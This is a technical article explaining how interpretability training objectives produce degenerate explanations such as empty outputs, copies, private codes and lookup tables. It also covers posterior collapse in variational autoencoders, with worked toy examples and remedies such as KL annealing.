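# Degenerate Explanations: How Interpretability Objectives Collapse and What Prevents It

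## What an interpretability objective asks for and what counts as a degenerate solution

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what trained models compute. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output using millions or billions of numbers, and reading those numbers directly reveals very little about why the input led to the output. Interpretability methods produce something easier to inspect: a highlighted part of the input, a list of concepts, a few lines of English, or a breakdown of the network into smaller parts.

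In many of these methods, a researcher writes down a score, called the training objective, and an optimiser searches for explanations that raise it. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and that people tend to want it when their real goals are hard to write as a simple function. One of his examples is a hiring algorithm, which should respect ethics and the law as well as productivity, although ethics usually can't be optimised directly. Learned explanations have the same problem, because their objective is a simple function standing in for a person's understanding, which nobody knows how to write down. Some explanations score very well on such a function without explaining anything.

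### Explainer, reader and score

Most trained explanations involve an explainer, which has access to the model and produces the explanation, and a reader, which gets only the explanation and has to recover what the model computed. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) describes this as a communication problem. A classifier labels a document, an explainer picks a few words from the document as its message, and a "layperson", either a human or a simple model such as a linear classifier, predicts the classifier's label from those words. The fraction of documents on which the two labels agree measures fidelity, which is how well the reader can recover the explained output or state from the explanation.

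Fidelity can't be the whole score, because an explainer that passes on everything gets full marks. So the objective also charges for length or complexity. Averaged over inputs, its general form is

$$\text{score} = \text{fidelity} - \lambda \times \text{complexity}$$

where λ is a weight that the researcher picks. For methods that select part of the input, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the quantity to maximise as the average of

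$$\log q(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)$$

Here *x* is the input, *s* marks the selected features, *m*(*x*, *s*) is the input with everything else masked, *q* is the probability that the reader assigns to the right answer *y*, and *R* grows with the size of the selection. The criticised methods train the explainer and the reader together, which causes much of the trouble.

The fidelity term often uses two quantities from information theory, KL divergence and mutual information. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions *p* and *q*, it is the sum of *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) over all outcomes *y*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as *q* gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under *p*. The unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2 and the nat if it is natural. Mutual information measures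 how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero for two separate coin tosses and one bit for a fair toss and an accurate record of it.

Different choices among these quantities can lead to the same objective. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) starts from the KL divergence between the label's distribution given the whole input and its distribution given only the selected features. The first distribution doesn't depend on the selection, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the log-probability of the right label, the first term in the formula above. L2X, an earlier selection method, maximises the mutual information between the selected features and the label, which is the same target for any fixed choice of features.

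Other methods explain an internal state of the model. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, such as one word of a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in English and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training loss is the squared distance between the original and reconstructed vectors. Together the two models form an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code, here a short text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the standard reason for restricting that code: if it were as large as the input, the network could copy the input.

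An interpretability objective can also work without a separate reader. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a language model's weights into thousands of small components and look for the few that matter on each input. They test this by ablation, which means removing or scaling down part of a network to see whether its output changes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes the method they build on, counts a component as causally important on an input if and only if it is needed to compute the model's output on that input. The network itself, run with the unimportant components ablated, takes the place of the reader. Fidelity is measured by the KL divergence between this network's output and the original output (smaller is better), and the complexity penalty applies to the components that remain in use.

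In all these objectives, the complexity term is the less well-founded of the two. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) calls length an imperfect heuristic for simplicity, since a short message may be obscure and a longer one easier to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues say the field lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a component is. Even with both terms fixed, several explanations may tie for the best score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as simplified stand-ins for a model, fitted to answer chosen questions about it, and argues that for common questions several incompatible stand-ins fit equally well.

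### Four kinds of degenerate solution

A degenerate solution is an explanation that scores well on the training objective but doesn't help a person understand how the model works. Degenerate solutions are a nuisance because their good scores make them look like successes, whereas a researcher can recognize an ordinary training failure by its poor score.

An **uninformative explanation** is the same, or nearly the same, whatever the input, so the reader can only guess the average case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report fidelity on a scale where a reader that always returns the mean activation scores zero, so an uninformative explanation also scores zero. Under an objective that penalizes complexity, it can still score best if the penalty for any informative explanation exceeds the gain in fidelity. Variational autoencoders have a well-known counterpart, posterior collapse, in which the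 latent code stops depending on the input.

A **copy** is as complex as the thing it explains. Bushnaq and colleagues note that without a demand for simplicity, one could call the whole network a single component and consider the decomposition finished. Copying comes in degrees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions huge, automatically extracted graphs of a model's computation that may be faithful but unreadable. Lipton similarly noted that decision trees and linear models, which are usually considered interpretable, can be less transparent than a compact neural network if the tree is deep enough or the linear model has enough inputs.

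A **private code** is a wording or pattern that conveys something other than its ordinary meaning to the co-trained reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how one could arise. The explainer determines the answer from one stretch of text, then passes on a different stretch that leads the reader to the same answer. In one invented example, the explainer classifies a mixed product review and passes on only the word "nice", which supports the classification but shows nothing about how the explainer reached it.

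Jethani and colleagues proved that the usual objective favours such codes. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with every feature selected, then the best-scoring explainer selects at most one feature per input and uses the choice of feature to encode the class. They also observed this in L2X, which reached 96% accuracy when limited to one pixel per image of a handwritten digit, although a person cannot identify a digit from a single pixel.

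Text is harder to judge, because fluent English looks meaningful even when the decoder relies on something other than its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld base their criticism on this gap, arguing that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose texts can be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that encoding and decoding work, not that the descriptions are good. That seems right. The figure doesn't show that the texts are a private code, but such a code could also produce it.

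**Fabricated structure** consists of parts or variables that the method supplies and the model does not use. Bushnaq and colleagues construct an example with one component for each training input. Each component reproduces the model's output on its input and is marked as important only there. A leftover component, never marked as important, makes the components sum to the original weights. This reconstructs the model's outputs on the training data perfectly with only one component per input, but it is just a lookup table of the training set and shows nothing about how the model works internally. Milder versions occur in practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports of plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain.

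### Three bits and five explanations

A small example model receives three fair random bits, b1, b2 and b3, and outputs b1 XOR b2, which is 1 when the first two bits differ and 0 when they match. The output does not depend on b3. The score is the reader's accuracy minus 0.1 for each input bit that the explanation shows.

| What the reader gets | Accuracy | Bits shown | Score | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
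| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Uninformative |
| All three bits | 1.0 | 3 | 0.7 | Copy |
| Bits 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 | Honest |
| Bit 1 if the output is 0, bit 2 if it is 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | Private code |
| The number of an entry in a stored table | 1.0 on inputs already seen | 0 | 1.0 | Fabricated structure |

The two highest scores go to the two worst explanations. Showing nothing misleads nobody, and a full copy contains the truth along with some clutter, but the private code is misleading. Its reader uses only the bit's position and ignores its value. A person who sees "bit 1 is 0" would naturally conclude that the output depends on bit 1 being 0, but bit 1 alone has zero mutual information with the output.

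Fidelity does not separate the bottom four rows. A reader with no information assigns probability 0.5 to each answer, which is one bit of KL divergence from the model's certain output. In the other rows the divergence is zero (for the table, only on inputs already seen). Mutual information does not separate them either, since the private code carries one bit about the output, as much as the honest explanation does. Only the complexity penalty distinguishes these explanations, and it ranks them in the wrong order.

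Tuning λ can make the honest explanation score higher than copying or showing nothing, but not higher than the code. With a penalty of *c* per bit, the honest explanation scores 1 − 2*c*, the copy 1 − 3*c* and the code 1 − *c*. The honest explanation beats the copy at any positive penalty, and it beats showing nothing at any penalty below 0.25. It never beats the code at a positive penalty, and at zero the two tie. An even shorter code shows nothing when the output is 0 and shows bit 1 when the output is 1. It uses half a bit on average and scores 0.95 at a penalty of 0.1 per bit, in line with the "at most one feature" of Jethani and colleagues.

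The table wins for another reason. The score penalizes input bits but not the entry number, which takes three bits to pick out one of eight entries. If the researcher penalized those bits too, the table's score would drop to 0.7, the same as the copy's. Testing on new data would also reveal the problem. If training covered six of the eight possible inputs, the reader would have no entry for the other two and would be right half the time on them. The private code would still work on new inputs because its explainer computes the XOR afresh each time, so good performance on held-out data is evidence against a lookup table but not against a code.

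A ranking of scores only identifies the optimum, and real training may not reach it. The result depends partly on where training starts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a suitable starting point and a KL penalty were together enough to keep their texts readable. But the digit experiment shows that optimisers do find codes, and Ellinson and colleagues provide further evidence that degenerate solutions occur in practice. They proved that the usual loss can favour leaving out features that matter, derived a bound on the rate of such errors, and measured rates that were often close to it.

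### The claim about adversaries

The private code works because its reader only receives messages from a cooperative explainer. This suggests applying adversarial pressure, by training or testing an explanation against an optimiser that searches for cases where it fails. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) does this with three networks. Merlin selects concepts that help Arthur, a classifier, find the right label. Morgana selects concepts meant to mislead Arthur, which isn't told which network made the selection. Completeness measures how often Arthur gets the right label from Merlin's selection. Soundness measures how often Arthur avoids a wrong label when given Morgana's selection, either by classifying correctly or by abstaining.

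In the three-bit case, Morgana can easily defeat the code by showing bit 1 when the output is 1, which makes a reader that goes by position answer 0. She cannot fool a reader that answers only when it sees bits 1 and 2, because their true values determine the output. Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same idea to weights, choosing ablations that do as much damage as possible.

Adversarial pressure cannot rule out every degenerate solution. A full copy of the input survives any search for a failure, so eliminating it requires a complexity penalty. The claim that *only* adversarial pressure rules out degenerate solutions is most plausible for private codes and fabricated structure.

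There are several rival remedies, and they behave quite differently on the three bits:

- **Limits on capacity.** Treviso and Martins keep the reader simple on purpose, since a powerful one might do well even with bad explanations, and they ban very common words from the messages to block trivial codes. But a linear reader can't compute XOR. It gets at most three of the four combinations of bits 1 and 2 right, which lowers the honest explanation to 0.55, while it reads the positional code without difficulty.
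- **A floor on information.** The method requires the explanation to carry some minimum amount of information. This excludes showing nothing. The code already carries its full bit and passes.
- **A reader trained separately.** Jethani and colleagues train the reader on random selections, so that it never sees the explainer's choices. Such a reader learns that the position of a lone bit means nothing, and the code falls to 0.4.

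Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but fill the hidden features with random draws from the data, which makes it much harder for the reader to detect what is missing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build the constraints into the model's own training, arguing that standard training never creates the structures that later explanations rely on.

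A model with eight possible inputs can't show how these remedies compare on real networks. A separately trained reader must handle every selection an explainer might make, and Ellinson and colleagues point out that the number of selections grows exponentially with the number of features. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that requiring complete robustness to an adversary can rule out decompositions they would intuitively accept, because the adversary can exploit random interference in circuitry that the model is barely using. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

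## Posterior collapse: how a variational autoencoder comes to ignore its latent code

Generative modelling has a problem similar to uninformative explanations, called posterior collapse, which researchers have studied since at least 2015. It occurs in variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that learn to generate data, such as images or sentences, from a short list of hidden numbers called a latent code. An encoder turns each input into a code and a decoder turns the code back into the input, so the encoder is roughly like an explainer and the decoder like its reader. In many training runs, the VAE undergoes posterior collapse, in which the encoder ends up producing the same distribution of codes for every input and the decoder generates plausible data without using them. The VAE's objective is simple enough that researchers can often calculate when collapse should happen, which is rarely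 possible for interpretability objectives.

### The evidence lower bound

A VAE assumes that each input *x* arises in two steps. A code *z* comes from a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), called the prior and usually a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1 for each number in the code). The input then comes from the decoder's distribution *p*(*x* | *z*). The probability of *x* is the average over all possible codes:

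$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

Training should make log *p*(*x*) large, but with a neural decoder nobody can compute this integral exactly. The encoder *q*(*z* | *x*) gets around the problem by approximating the posterior *p*(*z* | *x*), which is the distribution of codes that could have produced *x*. For any encoder at all,

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z \mid x)] + \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x))$$

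The last term is never negative, so without it the right-hand side is at most log *p*(*x*). What remains is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Splitting *p*(*x*, *z*) into *p*(*x* | *z*) times *p*(*z*) gives its usual form:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction and the second penalizes moving the code away from its prior, so the objective is fidelity minus complexity with a weight of one. In a β-VAE, the researcher multiplies the KL term by a chosen weight β. The KL term is zero exactly when the encoder returns the prior. If the encoder returns the prior for every input, the code carries no information.

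Averaged over the data, the KL term equals the mutual information between input and code plus the KL divergence between the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and the prior. Keeping this divergence small is useful because a VAE generates new data from codes drawn from the prior, but the mutual information is what makes the code useful. *λ-VAE* (2026) calls collapse an unintended consequence of this sum, since an optimiser given only the total can lower it by reducing either part.

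### Why an empty code can win

Suppose the decoder is flexible enough to match the data distribution without using *z*, so that *p*(*x* | *z*) equals that distribution for every *z*. With an empty code, the KL term is then zero and the reconstruction term averages −*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the data. This is optimal, because no model can give the data an average log-probability above −*H*, and the ELBO never exceeds the log-probability. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) calls this the auto-decoding limit.

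An informative code can at best tie with it. If the code costs *R* nats on average, it can improve reconstruction by at most *R* nats. Even the tie requires a perfect encoder, which is easier to see from the bound in its other form:

$$\text{ELBO} = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x))$$

A Gaussian encoder can usually only approximate the true posterior of an informative code, and the mismatch lowers the training objective. This penalty disappears if the code is empty, because the true posterior is then the prior, which the encoder can match exactly. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) makes the same point by treating a VAE as a compression scheme that sends the code first and then the data given the code. The model learns to use the code only if this two-part message is efficient.

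Real decoders are imperfect, so a code can still earn more than it costs.

### The linear case

In a simple linear VAE, the data vary along a single direction with mean zero and variance *v*, and the decoder multiplies a one-number code by a weight *w* and adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance *s*. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the best solution of a linear VAE matches that of probabilistic principal component analysis, an older statistical method that finds the directions along which data vary most. The solution therefore has a closed form.

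The model gives *x* a total variance of *w*² + *s*. The best fit makes this equal to *v*, so *w*² = *v* − *s*, which is possible only if *v* exceeds *s*. Otherwise the noise alone covers all the variation in the data, so the best weight is zero and the code carries no information about *x*.

When *v* does exceed *s*, the encoder's distribution for a given input has variance *s*/*v*, and its mean has an average square of 1 − *s*/*v*. The KL divergence of a Gaussian with mean *m* and variance *c* from the standard Gaussian is ½(*m*² + *c* − 1 − ln *c*). Averaged over inputs, everything except the logarithm cancels:

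$$\text{KL cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v}{s}$$

In return, the code reduces the average squared error from *v* to *s*, which raises the reconstruction term by (*v* − *s*)/2*s*. For *s* = 1, in nats:

| Data variance *v* | Reconstruction gain | KL cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the code is empty because using it would lower the score. Setting *w*² to 0.2, for instance, would lower it by about 0.02 nats. The middle row is more of a problem in practice. Using the code there would raise the score, but by so little that the objective barely pushes training toward using it.

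Weighting the KL term by β has the same effect on the best *w* and the best encoder as raising the noise from *s* to β*s*. The threshold becomes *v* > β*s*, and a direction above it carries ½ ln(*v*/β*s*) nats. At *s* = 1 and β = 2, the direction with variance 4 still carries 0.35 nats, and the one with variance 1.2 carries none. When data vary in many directions, the code loses them one at a time as β or *s* rises, starting with the direction of lowest variance.

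### The dispute over causes

The earliest account attributed collapse to the KL term combined with a strong decoder. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a VAE for sentences out of LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. An LSTM decoder predicts each word from the words before it, so it is a decent language model even without a code. In almost every run, the KL term fell to zero. They argued that the sampled code is mostly noise early in training, so the decoder improves faster by relying on the preceding words. Once it does, hardly any training signal reaches the encoder, and the model stays in this state.

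Their best evidence came from limiting what the decoder could see. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a VAE tuned to make some use of its code stored 2 nats per sentence in it and had a total loss of 101 nats, against 100 for an ordinary language model. When the decoder could no longer see the preceding words, the code carried 15 nats and lowered the loss from 135 to 125. So the code carries more information when the decoder can't get that information elsewhere. But this VAE modeled the text much worse than the one whose decoder could see the preceding words.

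He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, kept the strong decoder and the objective and changed only the training schedule. They started from the second form of the bound, whose KL term pulls the encoder and the model's true posterior towards each other. If the encoder learns slowly, this term pulls the true posterior back to the prior. In their experiment on synthetic sequences with a one-dimensional latent code, the true posterior for some inputs moved away from zero while the encoder's output stayed there, and later the true posterior returned to zero.

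They fixed this by training the encoder nearly to convergence before each decoder update, which took roughly 30 to 100 encoder steps, and returning to normal training once the mutual information between input and code stopped rising. Mutual information went from 0 to 3.0 nats on a corpus of Yahoo text and from 0 to 2.4 on Yelp reviews. In single runs on Yelp with a fixed number of encoder steps, 10 steps gave 1.0 nats and 30 gave 2.5, as expected if the lag caused the collapse. Since the objective and the networks were unchanged and the likelihood improved slightly, the collapsed solutions can't have been the best ones available. The fix also worked by training the encoder more, as a cooperative partner to the decoder, without adding an adversary.

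However, likelihood improved only slightly, from 329.0 to 328.2 nats per text on Yahoo and from 358.3 to 356.9 on Yelp. A plain LSTM language model with no latent code reached 328.0 on Yahoo. Anyone judging these models by likelihood alone would hardly notice the collapse.

Lucas and colleagues objected to blaming the KL term. In the linear model, they compared the ELBO with the exact log-likelihood, which involves no approximate encoder, and found that the ELBO adds no local maxima (solutions that no small change improves). When the noise is fixed too high, collapsed solutions are stable maxima of the exact likelihood too. If the linear model learns its noise level, it can escape collapse, because lowering the noise raises the likelihood and lets the model use the code.

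Deep networks only partly followed this pattern. The team trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on handwritten digits and counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. With the noise variance fixed at 10, about 90% of dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1, and none at 0.01. When the networks learned the noise variance, it ended at about 1.2 to 1.3 regardless of its starting value, but 74% of dimensions collapsed when it started at 10 and 27% when it started at 0.001. The linear theory does not predict that dependence on the starting value. Results on images of faces fit the pattern even less well, with 3% of dimensions collapsing at a fixed noise variance of 1 and 33% at 0.1.

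The KL term and the likelihood may not be competing explanations for collapse. In the linear example, the ELBO equals the exact log-likelihood at the optimum, so the ½ ln(*v*/*s*) term is part of the log-likelihood too. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, traced collapse to the prior pulling too strongly on the mean of the code. The prior is part of the model, so the exact likelihood also includes it.

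Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, pointed to a different problem, the difficulty of training deep networks. They proved that adding an arbitrarily small nonlinearity to a linear decoder can create a collapsed local minimum of the loss, on data that the model could reconstruct perfectly. They then trained plain autoencoders, with no KL term, at increasing depth. On images of clothing, the reconstruction error on the training data fell and then rose as the number of hidden layers increased from 1 to 10. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can, so the rise must come from optimisation. In a VAE, a large error that training can't remove raises the learned noise variance. In the terms of the linear example, *s* rises past *v* and the model stops using the code.

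Dai and colleagues also separated five situations that people had been calling posterior collapse:

- The model switches off latent dimensions it doesn't need, which is harmless and even desirable.
- The noise or β is fixed too high, so that collapse is the true optimum of the objective.
- A decoder with a flexible noise model puts unlimited probability density on a single data point and describes the rest badly.
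- A powerful decoder models the data alone, and the likelihood stays good although the code is empty.
- Training gets stuck in a bad local minimum.

Given this list, much of the dispute looks less sharp. Bowman and colleagues studied powerful decoders. He and colleagues did too, and showed that training with such decoders can also get stuck. Lucas and colleagues' linear analysis mostly concerns noise that is too high.

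In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) define a latent variable as non-identifiable if the probability of the data under the fitted model is the same whatever value the variable takes. They proved that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable. This follows directly from Bayes' rule, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times *p*(*x* | *z*), so it equals the prior exactly when *p*(*x* | *z*) doesn't vary with *z*.

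One of their examples is a model with two clusters and a flexible decoder, fitted to 5,000 points drawn from two clusters. One best fit gives each true cluster its own component. Another, with equal likelihood, makes both components identical, each covering the whole dataset, so the cluster label means nothing. If the data came from a single cluster, the label would mean nothing even in the correct fit.

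The theorem is correct, but it describes collapse more than it explains why collapse happens. It can't predict which of the two equally good fits a training run will reach, which is what He and colleagues and Dai and colleagues were trying to explain. It does show that better inference can't fix a model whose decoder ignores the code. Wang and colleagues note that an encoder that is too restrictive can also collapse while the exact posterior stays informative. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) continues this line of argument by connecting collapse to an old problem in factor analysis, that data do not fully determine the values of the hidden factors. It argues that the risk grows with every layer of latent variables.

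### Thresholds and phase transitions

More recent work has focused on predicting when collapse happens. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, studied a linear VAE trained on high-dimensional data made of a few signals plus noise. As the dimension grows, the random path of training converges to one described by a set of ordinary differential equations, whose fixed points can be analysed. Above a certain β, collapse is inevitable however long training runs. As β rises towards that value, the error plateaus for longer before it drops, so a run stopped early can look collapsed when it is only learning slowly. Training can reach the global optimum in this model, which suggests that bad local optima don't explain every case of collapse.

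Their companion paper, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, finds that more data does not prevent posterior collapse once β exceeds a threshold. The calculation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but experiments with nonlinear VAEs on real datasets showed the same behaviour.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the threshold to nonlinear networks with a Gaussian decoder and fixed noise. As in the linear case, the collapsed solution becomes stable against small changes when β*s* exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). The paper compares this to a phase transition, such as freezing, because the KL term falls to zero at the threshold and its slope changes abruptly there. The predicted critical noise variance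 was 23.78 for small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the predicted critical β was 22.15 for clothing images with *s* = 1. Trained networks, which were convolutional for the clothing images, collapsed close to both values.

That is a good result for such a simple formula, but the derivation treats the data as Gaussian, and a solution that is stable against small changes may not be the best one. The local minima that Dai and colleagues describe are stable collapsed solutions, even though much better ones exist. The rule also doesn't cover text decoders like the one that started the discussion.

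A critical β of 22 seems to conflict with Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, who proved that in a linear model the mutual information goes to zero for any β above 1. The difference is that their decoder learns its noise, separately for each direction. The one-direction example shows why this matters. With the best *w* and the best encoder substituted in, the part of the objective that depends on *s* is

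$$\frac{\beta - 1}{2}\ln s$$

for as long as the code is in use. If β is above 1, more noise always scores better, so *s* rises until the code closes and then continues up to *v*. At β = 1 the term vanishes and every noise level up to *v* ties. Learning the noise, which helped in the analysis of Lucas and colleagues, is therefore harmful once β exceeds 1 and the noise can adapt to each direction.

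Vu and colleagues studied disentanglement, the attempt to make each latent variable track one property of an image, such as shape or position. Two common scores for it measure the gap between how well the best and second-best latent variables predict a property. The gap is zero if the code is empty, because neither variable predicts anything, but also if both predict the property equally well, so a zero could mean either an empty code or a tangled one. On three image datasets, the scores peaked at intermediate β and fell at high β, more gradually than in the linear model.

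### Which causes carry over to interpretability

The penalty on information is the cause that carries over most directly to interpretability methods. In the three-bit example, showing nothing scored better than an honest explanation once the penalty exceeded 0.25 per bit. The weight λ corresponds to β, and the units of a method's reconstruction error correspond to *s*. Rescaling the error can therefore empty an explanation, just as raising the penalty can.

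A VAE's KL term is never smaller than the mutual information between input and code, so each nat the code conveys adds at least one nat to the penalty. A penalty on the number of selected features lacks this property because it counts the features but not the information conveyed by choosing them. In the three-bit example, at penalties between 0.25 and 1 per bit, the private code with the lowest penalty still scores better than showing nothing. Raising the penalty in that example produces private codes long before it leads to showing nothing.

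A reader is comparable to a strong decoder only if it has a source of information besides the explanation. Bowman and colleagues' decoder had the previous words. A reader that has to reconstruct an activation from the explanation alone has no such source, but one that also received the surrounding document could reconstruct much more of the activation without using the explanation. Uneven labels cause a milder form of the same problem. If 95% of documents belong to one class, a reader that always predicts that class is right 95% of the time without using the explanation.

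A lagging encoder could plausibly be a problem wherever the explainer and reader learn together, since a reader trained on poor early explanations may learn to ignore them. This is an inference from the shared structure, as He and colleagues tested only VAEs. The problem can't arise in the same way when the reader is already fixed, as with Jethani and colleagues' separately trained reader, or when the original network replaces the reader, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition.

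Bad local minima can affect any deep explainer, but they are the least misleading of these problems because fidelity is visibly poor. Vu and colleagues' learned-noise result applies only to methods that adjust their own tolerance for error during training. The definition of non-identifiability extends easily to a reader whose output doesn't depend on the explanation, but it covers only uninformative explanations.

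A private code, by contrast, can carry plenty of information without any of it meaning something to a person. Such a code is perfectly identifiable and counts as healthy by every measure in this literature. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their own remedy, an extra penalty on reconstruction error, preserves information in the code but does not ensure that the latent variables line up with the true factors behind the data.

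## Remedies for posterior collapse: annealing, free bits and architectural changes

Most of the standard remedies for posterior collapse date from 2015 to 2019. A remedy can change the path that training takes, the objective that determines which solution scores best, or the set of models that the network can represent. Changing the path does not help when the empty code is the best solution. Changing the objective can make an informative code score best instead, but the model then usually fits the data less well.

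### Equal bounds, unequal information

The ELBO is a sum of two terms, and models with the same sum can divide it very differently. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* calls the KL term the rate, *R*, and the negative of the reconstruction term the distortion, *D*, so the ELBO is −(*D* + *R*). If *H* is the entropy of the data and *I* is the mutual information between input and code, then

$$H - D \le I \le R$$

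The upper limit holds because the KL term equals the mutual information plus a non-negative term. The lower limit holds because a code can't reduce the decoder's uncertainty about the input by more than the information the code carries.

With flexible enough networks, both limits become exact and *D* = *H* − *R*. Every model on this line has the same ELBO, −*H*, whether its code is empty or stores the whole input, so the objective doesn't favour any of them. One experiment in the paper used data generated from a hidden two-valued variable plus noise, with 0.5 nats of mutual information between the variable and the observation. Training on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. Training the same networks to minimise *D* + |0.5 − *R*| reproduced it equally well with a rate of 0.4999 nats, and the code separated the two hidden values. Dozens of random starting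 points gave essentially the same results.

On images of handwritten digits, a VAE whose decoder predicts each pixel from earlier ones gave these results in nats:

| β | Rate | Distortion | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 |

The last two models differ by 0.3 nats in their ELBO. One reconstructs an image of a 2 as a slightly different 2. The other, which has an empty code, reconstructs an 8 as a 3.

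The simplest remedy is to train with β below 1, which changes the optimum. On the line *D* = *H* − *R*, the weighted loss is

$$D + \beta R = H - (1-\beta)R$$

Any β below 1 therefore pushes the rate to its maximum, and any β above 1 pushes it to zero. Real networks don't reach this line exactly, so intermediate values of β can select intermediate rates, but a suitable value is hard to choose. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) tried to reach a chosen rate by adjusting β in *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs*, but many attempts ended in collapse or a very large KL term. Very low values of β also make the model worse at generating. At β = 0.1, the digit model reconstructs its inputs almost perfectly but generates poor images from codes drawn from the prior.

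### KL annealing

KL annealing starts training with the KL weight β at or near 0 and raises it to 1. Bowman and colleagues introduced it for their sentence VAE. The KL penalty is negligible at first, so the encoder can learn a useful code before the decoder learns to model the data without one. The final objective is the ordinary ELBO, so annealing changes the path of training but not the optimum.

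Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, repeat the process several times. For *T* training steps, *M* cycles and a fraction *r* of each cycle spent raising β, the linear version of their schedule is

$$\tau_t = \frac{(t-1) \bmod (T/M)}{T/M}, \qquad \beta_t = \min(1,\ \tau_t / r)$$

By default *M* is 4 and *r* is 0.5, so in a run of 40,000 steps, β climbs for 5,000 steps, stays at 1 for 5,000, then drops back to 0 and starts again. With one cycle and a small *r*, the formula gives the usual monotone schedule. The restarts are meant to let the decoder learn again from the code, which has by then been trained on the full objective.

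On the Penn Treebank, the KL term rose from 0.91 nats with a monotone schedule to 1.96 with a cyclical one, and the ELBO improved slightly, from −102.63 to −102.46. The KL term rose more, from 0.27 to 4.10 nats, in a model that generates replies in telephone conversations. With the monotone schedule, that model's sample replies to a remark about universities were nearly all versions of "i'm not sure", while the cyclical schedule gave varied replies. Fu and colleagues also tested whether a lower average β could explain the gain. A monotone schedule that stopped at β = 0.5 raised the KL term to 9.6 nats but worsened the ELBO to −106.96, so a permanently lower penalty doesn't reproduce the effect of the cycles.

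The linear example from the previous section, with noise variance 1 and directions of variance 4, 1.2 and 0.8, shows the limits of annealing. Halfway up the schedule, at β = 0.5, the best code carries 1.04, 0.44 and 0.24 nats about the three directions. At β = 1 it carries 0.69, 0.09 and 0 nats, the same as without annealing, so the full penalty removes the information about the third direction that the code held earlier in the schedule.

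Annealing does speed up learning. If the encoder stays at its best setting and the decoder weight *w* is still small, *w* grows at a rate proportional to (*v* − β*s*)/(β*s*²), where *v* is the variance of the direction and *s* is the noise variance. For the direction of variance 1.2, the rate is 0.2 at β = 1 and 1.4 at β = 0.5, so the model learns to use that direction seven times as fast. Ichikawa and Hukushima also found that well-tuned annealing speeds up convergence in high-dimensional linear VAEs, though it can't prevent collapse when the final β is above their threshold.

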